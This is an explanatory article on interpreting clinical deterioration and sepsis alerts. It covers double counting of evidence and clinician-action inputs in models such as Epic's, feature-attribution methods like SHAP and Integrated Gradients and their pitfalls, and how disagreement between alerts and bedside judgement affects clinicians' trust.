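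All the ratios in the table also describe whole hospital stays, whereas a nurse receives one alert at one moment. Tuttle and colleagues measured performance both ways. They first took the highest score before sepsis for each patient who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

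Differences in tuning may explain part of that poor result, since the four systems that had tuned the model got hourly figures well above 0.62. The clinician's prior still has to cover the same period as the alert. A patient with a 7% chance of sepsis at some point in her stay has a much smaller chance of it in the next eight hours, so a doctor who starts from 7% will overestimate the immediate danger.

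### Counting the same facts twice

Multiplying the prior odds by a published likelihood ratio is correct only if the doctor's estimate and the alert are based on separate evidence. A doctor who puts the risk of sepsis at 30% has usually noticed a fever, a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and the model uses the same measurements. Alerts are therefore common among such patients whether or not they have sepsis. Suppose the alert occurs in 60% of those with sepsis and 50% of those without. The ratio within this group is 1.2, so the alert should move the doctor's estimate from 30% to 34%, even if the ratio across the whole hospital is much higher.

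In the extreme case, a system sends an alert whenever the heart rate is above 110. A doctor who has just read a heart rate of 112 knows the system will send an alert. The probability of that alert is 1 whether or not the patient has sepsis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alert shouldn't change the doctor's estimate of sepsis.

The doctor needs to know how many times more likely an alert is if the patient has sepsis than if she doesn't, given everything the doctor has already considered. The Epic validations can't supply this ratio, because nobody recorded what each doctor had considered. Their ratios best fit a clinician who knows only that the patient is in the hospital.

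Suppose that 4% of the patients on a ward deteriorate within 24 hours, and an alert gives one patient a 22% risk. Her odds of deteriorating are then about 6.8 times those of the average patient on the ward. Her doctor has already raised the estimate from 4% to 15% because of her pulse and breathing, which the alert also uses. If the doctor now multiplies the odds for 15% by 6.8, the estimate rises to 54%, but this counts her pulse and breathing twice.

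If the model is well calibrated, 22% is already a complete estimate of risk for patients with her recorded data. The doctor should compare it with their own estimate of 15% and ask why the two differ. The doctor may have missed a laboratory result or given too little weight to the respiratory rate, or may have good reason to think this patient is safer than others with the same data.

An alert based on familiar vital signs can still be useful to a doctor who hasn't looked at the patient's record since the morning, or who has looked but misjudged the numbers. A doctor who has judged them well should change their estimate very little.

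### Alerts that follow the doctor's own orders

Double counting is harder to notice when the model's inputs include clinicians' own actions, such as ordering a test. If the lactate order pushed the hypothetical patient's risk estimate over the threshold, the alert partly reflects her doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who treats the alert as a second opinion becomes more confident without having learned anything new about the patient.

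A colleague who doesn't know about the lactate order can learn something from the alert, even if the information is second-hand. CONCERN depends on this. The nurse whose extra checks turned the circle yellow learns little from the colour, but a doctor who sees it may learn that the nurse is worried. Wan and colleagues reported that, in CONCERN's randomised trial, patients in units using it had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays than patients in units with usual care. The trial tested the display and the staff training along with the model, so the result can't be credited to the nurses' recorded activity alone. But it shows that a model can rely on care-activity inputs and still be part of a system that helps patients.

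Good test results for a model that uses clinicians' actions as inputs may be a poor guide to how it performs before anyone is worried. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain that training rewards any input that helps to predict the outcome, whether it describes the patient's body or a clinician's response to it. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models with only administrative and care-activity data performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

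Patients whom nobody suspects of being ill won't have a lactate order in their records, and they are the patients for whom an early warning would matter most. Checking for the familiar error of letting a model use information from the future wouldn't reveal this problem, because the lactate order was already in the record when the model made its prediction.

Yang and colleagues take their evidence on the first Epic model from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which covers 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of those stays. The researchers first scored the model on all its predictions up to discharge, then only on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they excluded every prediction made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment (an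 order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% means a likelihood ratio of about 1, and an alert at that stage should not have changed anyone's estimate. This matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

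Some of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from having to predict sepsis earlier and from less data, which is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and it also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model fell by 0.15 and the comparison model by 0.09, so perhaps less than half of the Epic model's fall came from its use of orders, which reflect clinicians' suspicions.

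Even that is a rough guess. Yang and colleagues point out that removing later predictions also changes the mix of patients and the time left before sepsis, so the difference can't directly measure what clinical judgement contributes. A worried nurse also takes vital signs more often, so a model that doesn't use orders may still reflect suspicion. But some orders reflect no suspicion. In the Michigan data, 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, the standard bundles of tests that staff can request together.

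The updated model does much better on a similar test. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off time back to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture. The AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the four systems. In the cases the model detected, the score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the system. The first version also did worse than the update on this test, so the better result isn't simply due to an easier group of patients.

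Testing the updated model in live use may have made it look more accurate than it was. Staff could see its alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. The definition also left out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, and an alert might have helped those patients most.

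An order is also a late sign of suspicion. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition used in the validations of the updated model. People reading a short case in a study of sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than a doctor caring for a full ward. But the result is a reason to discount claims that a model detects sepsis several hours "early" if those hours are counted back from when the patient met the formal definition.

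The most direct evidence of what an alert adds is how often it identifies a patient whom staff have missed. In the 2021 study, Wong and colleagues found that the first Epic model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. To find them, staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, about 38 stays for each patient found.

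### What the clinician can see

The clinician also has information that the model lacks, which can justify an estimate far from the number on the screen. If the invented patient is newly confused and her abdomen is rigid, her doctor's estimate should be well above 22%. If she is alert, walking to the bathroom and overdue for her painkillers, the doctor has some reason to go below 22%. The planned course of care also matters, because a fast pulse that is unremarkable a few hours after an operation is more worrying on a day when the surgeon expected it to have settled.

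*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that staff often notice at the bedside but record inconsistently, including agitation, difficulty speaking, uncontrolled pain and a failure to respond to treatment. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* (2021) cites studies in which doctors' overall impressions were about as accurate as clinical scores for patients arriving in the emergency department with suspected heart failure, pneumonia and some other conditions.

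On the wards, researchers have mostly studied nurses. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four medical and surgical units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift, and again if it changed. The ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours, but only 169 events occurred in 31,159 patient-shifts, so even a very worried nurse was predicting a rare event. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (2025) reports that in one hospital, MEWS taken six hours before a rapid response call did not by itself usefully predict transfer to intensive care.

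Later studies have measured clinicians' concern indirectly and combined it with a model. Wan and colleagues tested a regression that used only the counts of recorded observations. Its AUROC was 0.67, the same as that of MEWS, so how often nurses checked a patient was as informative as the vital signs they found. A regression that combined the counts with the vital signs reached 0.71, which suggests that the counts added information the vital signs lacked.

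Arvelo and colleagues used the pager messages that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center sent one another about patients. They trained a model on the ten most recent messages about each patient, leaving out the last three hours before a deterioration so that it couldn't simply learn from calls for help. They compared it with the Epic Deterioration Index on events in the next 12 hours:

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
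|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pager messages | 0.724 | 14.0% | 98.0% | 6.2% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.773 | 17.0% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| Both combined | 0.797 | 25.1% | 97.9% | 10.1% |

Combining the two sets of predictions helped because their correlation was only about 0.3. At almost the same specificity, the likelihood ratio for an alert rose from about 8.5 with the Epic index to about 12 with both. The comparison somewhat favours the combined model, because it made predictions only when there was a new message, and more than half of the deteriorations had no new message in the six hours before them. A message may also just report a blood pressure, so the model wasn't using intuition alone.

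None of these studies compared a doctor's percentage estimate with the model's for the same ward patient. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, came closer, but in cancer care. They asked 51 oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer, before and after seeing a hypothetical algorithm's estimate. At first, 54.9% of the answers were within a third of the figure from a prognostic index. The algorithm's estimate raised this by 20.9 percentage points.

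The researchers had built the algorithm's estimates around the figures they used as the correct answers, so moving towards the algorithm was bound to make the oncologists look more accurate. The experiment shows that doctors will change an estimate when a model gives them a number, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a good number from a bad one. Accuracy improved when the algorithm gave a life expectancy in months, but not when it rated the patient's prognosis as good or poor compared with the doctor's other patients. In both cases, the oncologists recommended palliative care and discussions of future care about as often as before.

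## How to read the list of influential inputs

The software calculates the contributions in a ranked list by comparing the patient with a reference patient, often an average one, and dividing the difference between their estimates among the inputs. There is more than one reasonable way to divide it. People often misread the list because they forget that the contributions are relative to the reference patient.

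### From a 4% reference to a 22% estimate

Suppose the model scoring the invented patient is a logistic regression, and the reference is an average ward patient with a 4% risk. The model's weighted sum, z, is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A 4% risk means odds of 0.04 / 0.96 and log-odds of −3.18.

An input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value. If respiratory rate has a weight of 0.1 per breath per minute and a reference value of 17, a rate of 24 contributes 7 × 0.1, or 0.7.

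| Input | Contribution to the log-odds | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate of 24 | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Heart rate of 112 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Lactate test ordered | +0.4 | 1.5 |
| Frequent nursing notes | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Age of 71 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| Temperature of 37.9 °C | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The contributions add up to 1.9. Adding this to −3.18 gives −1.28, which is a risk of 22%.

A contribution is a change in log-odds, so its effect in percentage points depends on the risk before it is added. Adding 0.7 to the reference patient's log-odds raises the risk from 4% to 8%, but adding the same 0.7 after the other five contributions raises it from 12% to 22%.

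The lactate order and the nursing notes are care-activity inputs, and together they add 0.7 to the log-odds. Without them, the log-odds would be −1.98 and the risk about 12%, below the hospital's alert threshold of 15%. Without the lactate order alone, the risk would be 16%, still above the threshold, so the alert depended on the doctor's and nurse's actions taken together.

The 12% is only a rough estimate for a patient with her age and vital signs and an average amount of care activity. It therefore still reflects staff behaviour, in this case that of staff who aren't especially worried. A model trained without the two inputs would also have different weights. Doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients who look ill, and those patients often breathe fast, so the order gets some of the weight that respiratory rate would otherwise get. If developers retrained the model without the order,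 the weight for respiratory rate would probably rise, and her estimate could be well above 12%.

### Shapley values

In this regression, fast breathing adds 0.7 whatever the patient's pulse. Many newer models let inputs interact, so fast breathing counts for more when the pulse is fast too. The contribution of fast breathing then depends on whether the software adds it before or after the pulse. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each input's contribution over every possible order.

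Suppose a second model uses only breathing and pulse. Compared with the reference patient, the invented patient's breathing alone adds 0.4 to the log-odds, her pulse alone adds 0.2, and the two together add 1.2. Counting breathing first credits it with 0.4 and the pulse with the remaining 0.8. Counting the pulse first credits it with 0.2 and breathing with 1.0. Averaging the two orders gives 0.7 for breathing and 0.5 for the pulse.

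Those are the same two numbers as in the regression, so nobody could tell from the list that the models behave differently. If her pulse returned to the reference rate and her breathing stayed fast, the log-odds would fall by 0.5 in the regression and by 0.8 in the second model.

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values calculated for the inputs always add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the reference output.

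A model with 55 inputs has about 36 quadrillion such sets, so software has to take shortcuts. The best-known package is SHAP, and many screens and papers call the contributions SHAP values. Clinicians may need the term explained. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a cardiovascular clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", though most participants found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation.

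Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, advise against using a general-purpose version of SHAP for neural networks and estimated that it would need 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions. That is about eight seconds per prediction, so the delay would be a serious problem for a team checking a whole model but much less of one for a ward that needs an explanation for a single alert.

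### Integrated Gradients and data over time

Integrated Gradients is another way to divide the credit, for models such as neural networks whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. The software starts with the reference patient's values and moves all of them towards the real patient's values together, in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each input. An input's contribution is its average sensitivity along the way, multiplied by how far the input moved:

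IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the patient's data, r is the reference data, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. These contributions also add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the reference.

The software has to measure the sensitivity along the whole path because the sensitivity at the end alone can mislead. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a temperature of 38.9 °C. A small change from there may hardly affect the estimate, since she has a fever either way. On the path up from 36.7 °C, the estimate may rise steeply near 38 °C, and Integrated Gradients counts that rise.

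When a model uses a series of measurements, each reading at each time gets its own contribution. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the risk of death or intensive-care transfer within 24 hours from 55 inputs. In one example, the influential input was the concentration of oxygen a patient was breathing 25.8 hours after her admission. Its contribution was displayed as 4.5, meaning 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution of her other readings. A number rescaled this way shows how much a reading stands out, but it can't be added to the others to get the risk.

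The number of contributions can be very large. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, worked with 231 inputs at five-minute intervals over a week of intensive care, or 465,696 readings for one patient. To make a list short enough to read, somebody has to choose whether to add up the contributions of each vital sign's readings, average them or show only the largest. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* proposes separating the credit for a reading's value from the credit for its timing.

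### Counterfactual and rule-based explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the inputs would bring the estimate below the threshold. The 15% threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.73, so the invented patient's log-odds of −1.28 would have to fall by a little more than 0.45. With the regression, a respiratory rate of 19 instead of 24 would be enough and would give a risk of 14%. Removing the lactate order and the frequent notes would also be enough, but it would not make her safer. A doctor has to judge separately whether a change that lowers the estimate would also help the patient.

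Brown and colleagues used a method that searches for the smallest number of inputs to replace with another patient's values. In their example, the estimate would have dropped below the top 5% of risk if the patient had had a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, higher blood pressure and less added oxygen. The same patient may have several such sets of changes, and the screen usually shows only one.

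A rule-based explanation gives conditions that are enough for the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. For the invented patient, one such rule is a respiratory rate of at least 24, a heart rate of at least 112 and a lactate order. Together, these keep her above the 15% threshold whether her age, temperature and nursing notes have her own values or the reference ones. Another patient could be above the threshold without meeting any of these conditions, so not meeting them doesn't rule out risk.

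The numbers in a rule are also easy to mistake for medical limits. One rule in Brown and colleagues' study included a lactate above 1.4 and an oxygen concentration above 21%, although a lactate of 1.4 is normal and ordinary air is 21% oxygen. The rule meant only that when both conditions held, along with a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, other changes were unlikely to lower the estimate. Clinicians in the study rated ranked lists more favourably than counterfactuals or rules.

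### Common misreadings

An input's contribution reflects a pattern in past records, which may not be causal. Hardt and colleagues give the example of norepinephrine, a drug that doctors give to patients in shock. A model may raise a patient's estimated risk of death when the record includes the drug, even though the drug lowers that risk.

A less obvious example is a patient on a ventilator who took in 500 ml of air with each breath. This is a normal volume, but the model linked it to high risk, partly because staff record this measurement only for patients with a breathing tube. Even among those patients, 500 ml was a bad sign, because doctors more often set the ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, when the patient was seriously ill.

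Documentation habits can reverse the direction of an input's contribution. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, more severe anxiety and self-harm lowered the prediction of suicidal thinking. The researchers suspected that clinicians emphasised different symptoms when they wrote up complicated visits. Similarly, the −0.1 for the invented patient's temperature doesn't show that a mild fever protects her.

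A patient's list can also differ from the model's general ranking, which averages the size of each input's contributions over many patients. Oxygen saturation might matter most across the ward but contribute nothing for a patient whose saturation is at the reference level. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which input had contributed most to one patient's predicted heart disease. On a dashboard that showed both rankings side by side, all five incorrectly gave the top input in the general ranking, though two noticed that the question could be read either way. With a chat tool that gave only the patient's own contributions, four of the five answered correctly. The study was tiny, and the researchers had excluded another five submissions.

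Correlated inputs split the credit for a single finding. Suppose low blood pressure adds 0.9 to a patient's log-odds, and the model uses systolic, diastolic and mean pressure as separate inputs. Each might get 0.3, and all three would then rank below a heart rate with 0.5, although blood pressure contributed more in total. A reader could therefore underrate blood pressure, or make the opposite mistake and count its three entries as three separate warnings. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of calcium in the heart's arteries, warns that such shared information can affect individual SHAP contributions. To calculate these contributions, the software may also need the model's output for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a normal systolic pressure with a very low mean pressure.

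Each contribution depends on the reference patient. The invented patient's heart rate contributes 0.5 if the weight is 0.02 per beat and the reference rate is 87. If the software compared her with other patients two days after bowel surgery, whose average heart rate might be 97, hers would contribute only 0.3. Her risk would still be 22%, but the starting point would be higher.

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) report in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* that sodium appeared to raise the risk in almost every case when their software multiplied each weight by the raw measurement, without subtracting a reference value. A normal blood sodium is around 140, so even a weight of 0.01 would give it a contribution of 1.4, twice that of the invented patient's breathing. Subtracting a normal value first would have brought most of these contributions close to zero.

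An item missing from the list may still have mattered. Brown and colleagues listed only five to seven of their model's 55 inputs for each patient. If 48 unlisted inputs each add 0.02, together they add almost 1.0, more than the largest item on the invented patient's list. An important finding may also be missing because the model has no input for it, as with a rigid abdomen, or because the result isn't back yet, as with that patient's lactate.

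Missing values can be harder to notice. Yu and colleagues replaced them with the median from their training data, including 91.7% of temperatures in records from other hospitals. If the reference patient also has the median temperature, a filled-in value contributes exactly zero. A nurse reading the list might conclude that the patient's temperature was unremarkable when nobody had recorded it.

### Why a risk is high and why it has risen

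A doctor returning to a patient often wants to know what has changed. Suppose the invented patient's estimate was 12% at 8 a.m. and 22% at noon:

| Input | Contribution at 8 a.m. | Contribution at noon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Heart rate | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Lactate test ordered | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Nursing notes | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
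| Temperature | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | +1.2 | +1.9 | +0.7 |

Respiratory rate is the main reason her risk is high at noon, but it had hardly changed since the morning. The lactate order and the extra notes account for 0.6 of the 0.7 rise. A nurse who saw only the noon list could easily think faster breathing had set off the alert.

Hardt and colleagues explained rises in a patient's predicted risk by comparing her readings with those available at the doctor's last review. Their version of Integrated Gradients carries those earlier readings forward as the reference. If the doctor last reviewed the patient at 1.30 p.m., and her temperature was 37.8 °C at 1 p.m., 37.9 °C at 2 p.m. and 38.3 °C at 3 p.m., the reference has 37.8 °C at all three times. Because the reference keeps the same measurement times, the contributions reflect changes in the readings, not the fact that staff took them.

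To test this, an intensive-care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts for patients whose estimated risk of dying in hospital had risen by at least half, to 20% or more, between 12 and 24 hours after admission. Each method picked three recent results per patient, and the reviewers judged whether these showed that the patient had got worse. They agreed with 57% of the results picked by the adapted Integrated Gradients, 52% of those picked by simple statistics linking each result to death, and 24% of random picks. The confidence intervals for Integrated Gradients and the simple statistics overlap widely, so Integrated Gradients may be no better. The alerts also came from a different model than the explanations, so the test can show whether the picks made clinical sense but not why the alerts went off.

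The case of a patient with presumed sepsis, whose risk had risen from 62% to 86%, shows the practical difference. The simple statistics picked a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen saturation of 100%, but each of these was already abnormal or had not changed. Integrated Gradients also picked urine output, along with falls in diastolic pressure from 72 to 55 and in mean pressure from 95 to 74. Neither pressure was low enough to require emergency action by itself, but the fall warranted an urgent search for its cause.

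Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Delta-XAI* that, with SHAP or Integrated Gradients and a fixed reference, subtracting the earlier contributions from the later ones, as in the table, accounts exactly for the change in the model's output. For some other methods, subtraction gives misleading results. The proof also covers models that read only a recent stretch of the record, such as the last 24 hours. In these models, an estimate can rise without any new reading because a reassuring one is now too old to be included.

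Kim and colleagues also warn about models that fill gaps by repeating the last reading. A standard explanation may give the repeated value a large contribution, and a doctor could mistake it for a new measurement. Their example is constructed, so how often this happens on wards is unknown. The same team's *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to explain the change between consecutive predictions and is meant to be fast enough for live monitoring.

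The list can also change while the patient's condition stays much the same. Yadav and Subbian compared explanations at two moments five minutes apart for each of two intensive-care patients with circulatory failure. The contributions calculated by Integrated Gradients, SHAP-based methods and several others shifted sharply, although the patients' condition was unlikely to have changed much in that time. The researchers chose the two patients themselves, and the shifts may partly reflect an unstable model. Still, a change in the list over five minutes is weak evidence that the patient's condition has changed.

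### Why two methods can rank inputs differently

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same model and the same reference patient. Suppose the model adds 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.6ab³ to the log-odds, where a is 0 at the reference respiratory rate and 1 at the patient's, and b is defined the same way for heart rate. As in the earlier example, changing only the respiratory rate adds 0.4, changing only the heart rate adds 0.2, and changing both adds 1.2, so the Shapley values are again 0.7 and 0.5.

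Integrated Gradients also accounts for the values in between. Because of the b³, most of the joint effect appears only as the pulse gets close to the patient's own, where the output is very sensitive to the pulse. The method gives the pulse 0.65 and breathing 0.55. Both pairs of numbers add up to 1.2 and both calculations are correct, but they rank different vital signs first.

Deep Taylor Decomposition traces a neural network's output back through its layers. It gives only positive numbers, so it can't show that an input lowered the risk. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for them, so its results depend on which copies it makes and how much weight it gives each one.

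Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, measured the disagreement with records from adult wards at a Brisbane hospital. They trained a regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network to predict whether a patient would have a "red flag" alert, such as a dangerously low blood pressure, in the next eight hours. They explained the trees with SHAP, the neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, and the regression by its weights. A companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues), gives the general rankings for similar models:

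| Rank | SHAP | Regression weights | Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Number of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of respiratory rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
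| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Only oxygen saturation is in all three lists. Each list also has at least one care-activity input, such as the number of times staff recorded vital signs.

In the 2023 study, the methods usually agreed on the first input for an individual patient but rarely on the ones after it. They all put the same input first for 82–84% of the patients whose deterioration the models had correctly predicted. They agreed on the top two, in either order, for 20% of these patients, and on the top three for less than 3%. With models that predicted children's readmission to hospital, the methods agreed on the first input for only 55%.

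These figures probably make the explanations look less consistent than they are. The methods had to agree across five rounds of training, and they explained different models, which may actually have relied on different inputs. Vital signs are also correlated, so two different lists can describe the same illness. A low oxygen saturation and a high oxygen flow rate, for example, may both reflect failing lungs. A clinician also has little reason to care whether an item is ranked third or sixth. The direction of the first item was much more dependable. The trees and the neural network agreed on whether it raised or lowered the risk in 99% of cases, compared with 58% across all inputs.

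Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the first item matched the measurement that later triggered the red flag. It matched in 48% of cases for SHAP with the decision trees, 69% for SHAP with the neural network, and 73% for Deep Taylor Decomposition. The figure for the trees was low mostly because length of stay or another administrative item, which could not match a vital sign, came first in 37% of cases. Without those cases, the match rate was 75–80% for every method. The team's 2024 paper, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, reports similar figures and concludes that such explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may offer useful insights.

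That conclusion is sensible advice for doctors, but a mismatch with the trigger doesn't show that an explanation was wrong about the model. If the trees did rely on length of stay, a list that put it first was accurate, even though it didn't help doctors work out what was about to go wrong with the patient.

### Testing whether the list reflects the model

An explanation is faithful if the inputs it ranks highly are the ones that drove the model's output. Researchers now routinely provide explanations. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) found them in 64 of 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*. Only 27 of those studies tested the model on outside data, so an explanation is little evidence that the model has been well checked.

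The usual test of faithfulness is to remove inputs and measure how much the prediction changes. If a list is faithful, removing the top items should change the prediction a lot, and removing the bottom ones should change it little. Fan and colleagues ran this test on six methods of ranking inputs, using intensive-care records, three types of neural network and three tasks (predicting death, length of stay and a serious complication of diabetes). They also included a baseline that ranked the inputs at random.

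Integrated Gradients and SHAP beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task, and Integrated Gradients beat SHAP in seven. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients, each lost to the random ranking in three combinations. GIM, designed for language models, lost in two. A hospital that installs LIME, DeepLIFT or GIM could therefore be showing its staff a list no better than chance, at least for some models.

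The best-performing method works only with networks that use attention, which gives different weights to different parts of the input. It combines those weights with the sensitivity of the output. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster. In 2019, Hardt and colleagues found that attention weights were little better than random at picking results that clinicians considered signs of deterioration. The newer method uses more than the raw weights, and Fan and colleagues tested whether the inputs affected the model's output, not whether they made sense to a doctor.

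Removal tests also have a weakness, because software can't delete a heart rate without putting another value in its place. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues compared replacement values on intensive-care data. Replacing readings with zero produced highly unrealistic patient data and changed the predictions about twice as much as repeating the previous reading did. Some of the apparent effect of removing an "important" input may therefore come from giving the model data unlike anything in its training.

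*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) scores faithfulness separately from clinical plausibility. It measures plausibility by whether the highlighted readings are severe by the standards of an established organ-failure score. A doctor at the bedside can judge only plausibility. If the invented patient's list showed only her breathing and pulse, it would look more convincing than one that also included the lactate order and the nursing notes, but it would omit the two inputs that took her over the threshold.

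## Which mismatches lead clinicians to distrust an alert

A mismatch is any difference between an alert or its explanation and the clinician's own reading of the patient. For example, a doctor may trust an alert less if a lactate order and a count of nursing notes rank high on its list of contributing factors, even if the list describes the model accurately. Some mismatches are good evidence that the risk estimate is wrong for this patient. Others only show that the clinician and the model have different information, or that the alert is correct but useless.

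Trust here means a clinician's stated confidence in the system, and reliance means how closely their decisions actually follow it. A nurse can distrust an alert and still carry out its protocol. Most of the evidence on mismatches comes from interviews and surveys, so it is more informative about trust than about reliance.

Schwartz and colleagues (2022) conducted the most detailed interviews, which were about CONCERN, the score that draws on nurses' documentation. Two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system introduced it on 24 units between July and September 2020. From December 2020, the researchers interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used it for one to six months. The participants' average age was 31, and none worked in intensive care. They knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism.

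### The estimate contradicts the bedside impression

CONCERN's users mostly judged its accuracy by comparing the colour of the circle with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't. The physician assistant said that staff noticed the score but didn't really discuss it, because it sometimes didn't match how the patient was doing. A nurse said that seeing a green circle for a patient they were worried about could damage their trust. Nobody asked for a measure of the model's accuracy, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they agreed it would help.

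A single disagreement between a doctor and a model is a poor test of the model. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 22% risk of deteriorating within 24 hours, about 78 of them will not deteriorate in that time. Doctors who doubted those 78 alerts will feel they were right, even though the model worked as intended. Agreement is also weak evidence if the doctor and the model both reacted to the same fast pulse.

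Some users were less bothered by disagreement with the score because they treated it as one piece of information among many. One nurse occasionally wondered why a patient who had needed attention all day wasn't marked red, but this didn't happen often enough to make the nurse dismiss the score. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that disagreement damages trust more when the clinician depends on the system for the decision.

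There is little evidence on who is right when clinicians and alerts disagree, but a study in a Utah emergency department allows a rough comparison. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how the hospital ran a learned sepsis model alongside a check by triage nurses in 2009 and 2010. When a patient had a fever, fast pulse, low blood pressure or fast breathing, the record prompted the nurse to consider whether the patient had a new infection. The nurses flagged 54% of the 352 cases of severe sepsis, and the model flagged 76%. The model caught 100 cases that the nurses missed, and the nurses caught 22 that the model missed.

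The model also raised more false alerts, but it would still have caught 70% of the cases at a threshold that matched the nurses' false-positive rate. The comparison also favours the model because the nurses judged patients at triage, while the model could use results collected over an hour or more. It still shows that a quick impression that a patient seems well is a weak reason to overrule an alert.

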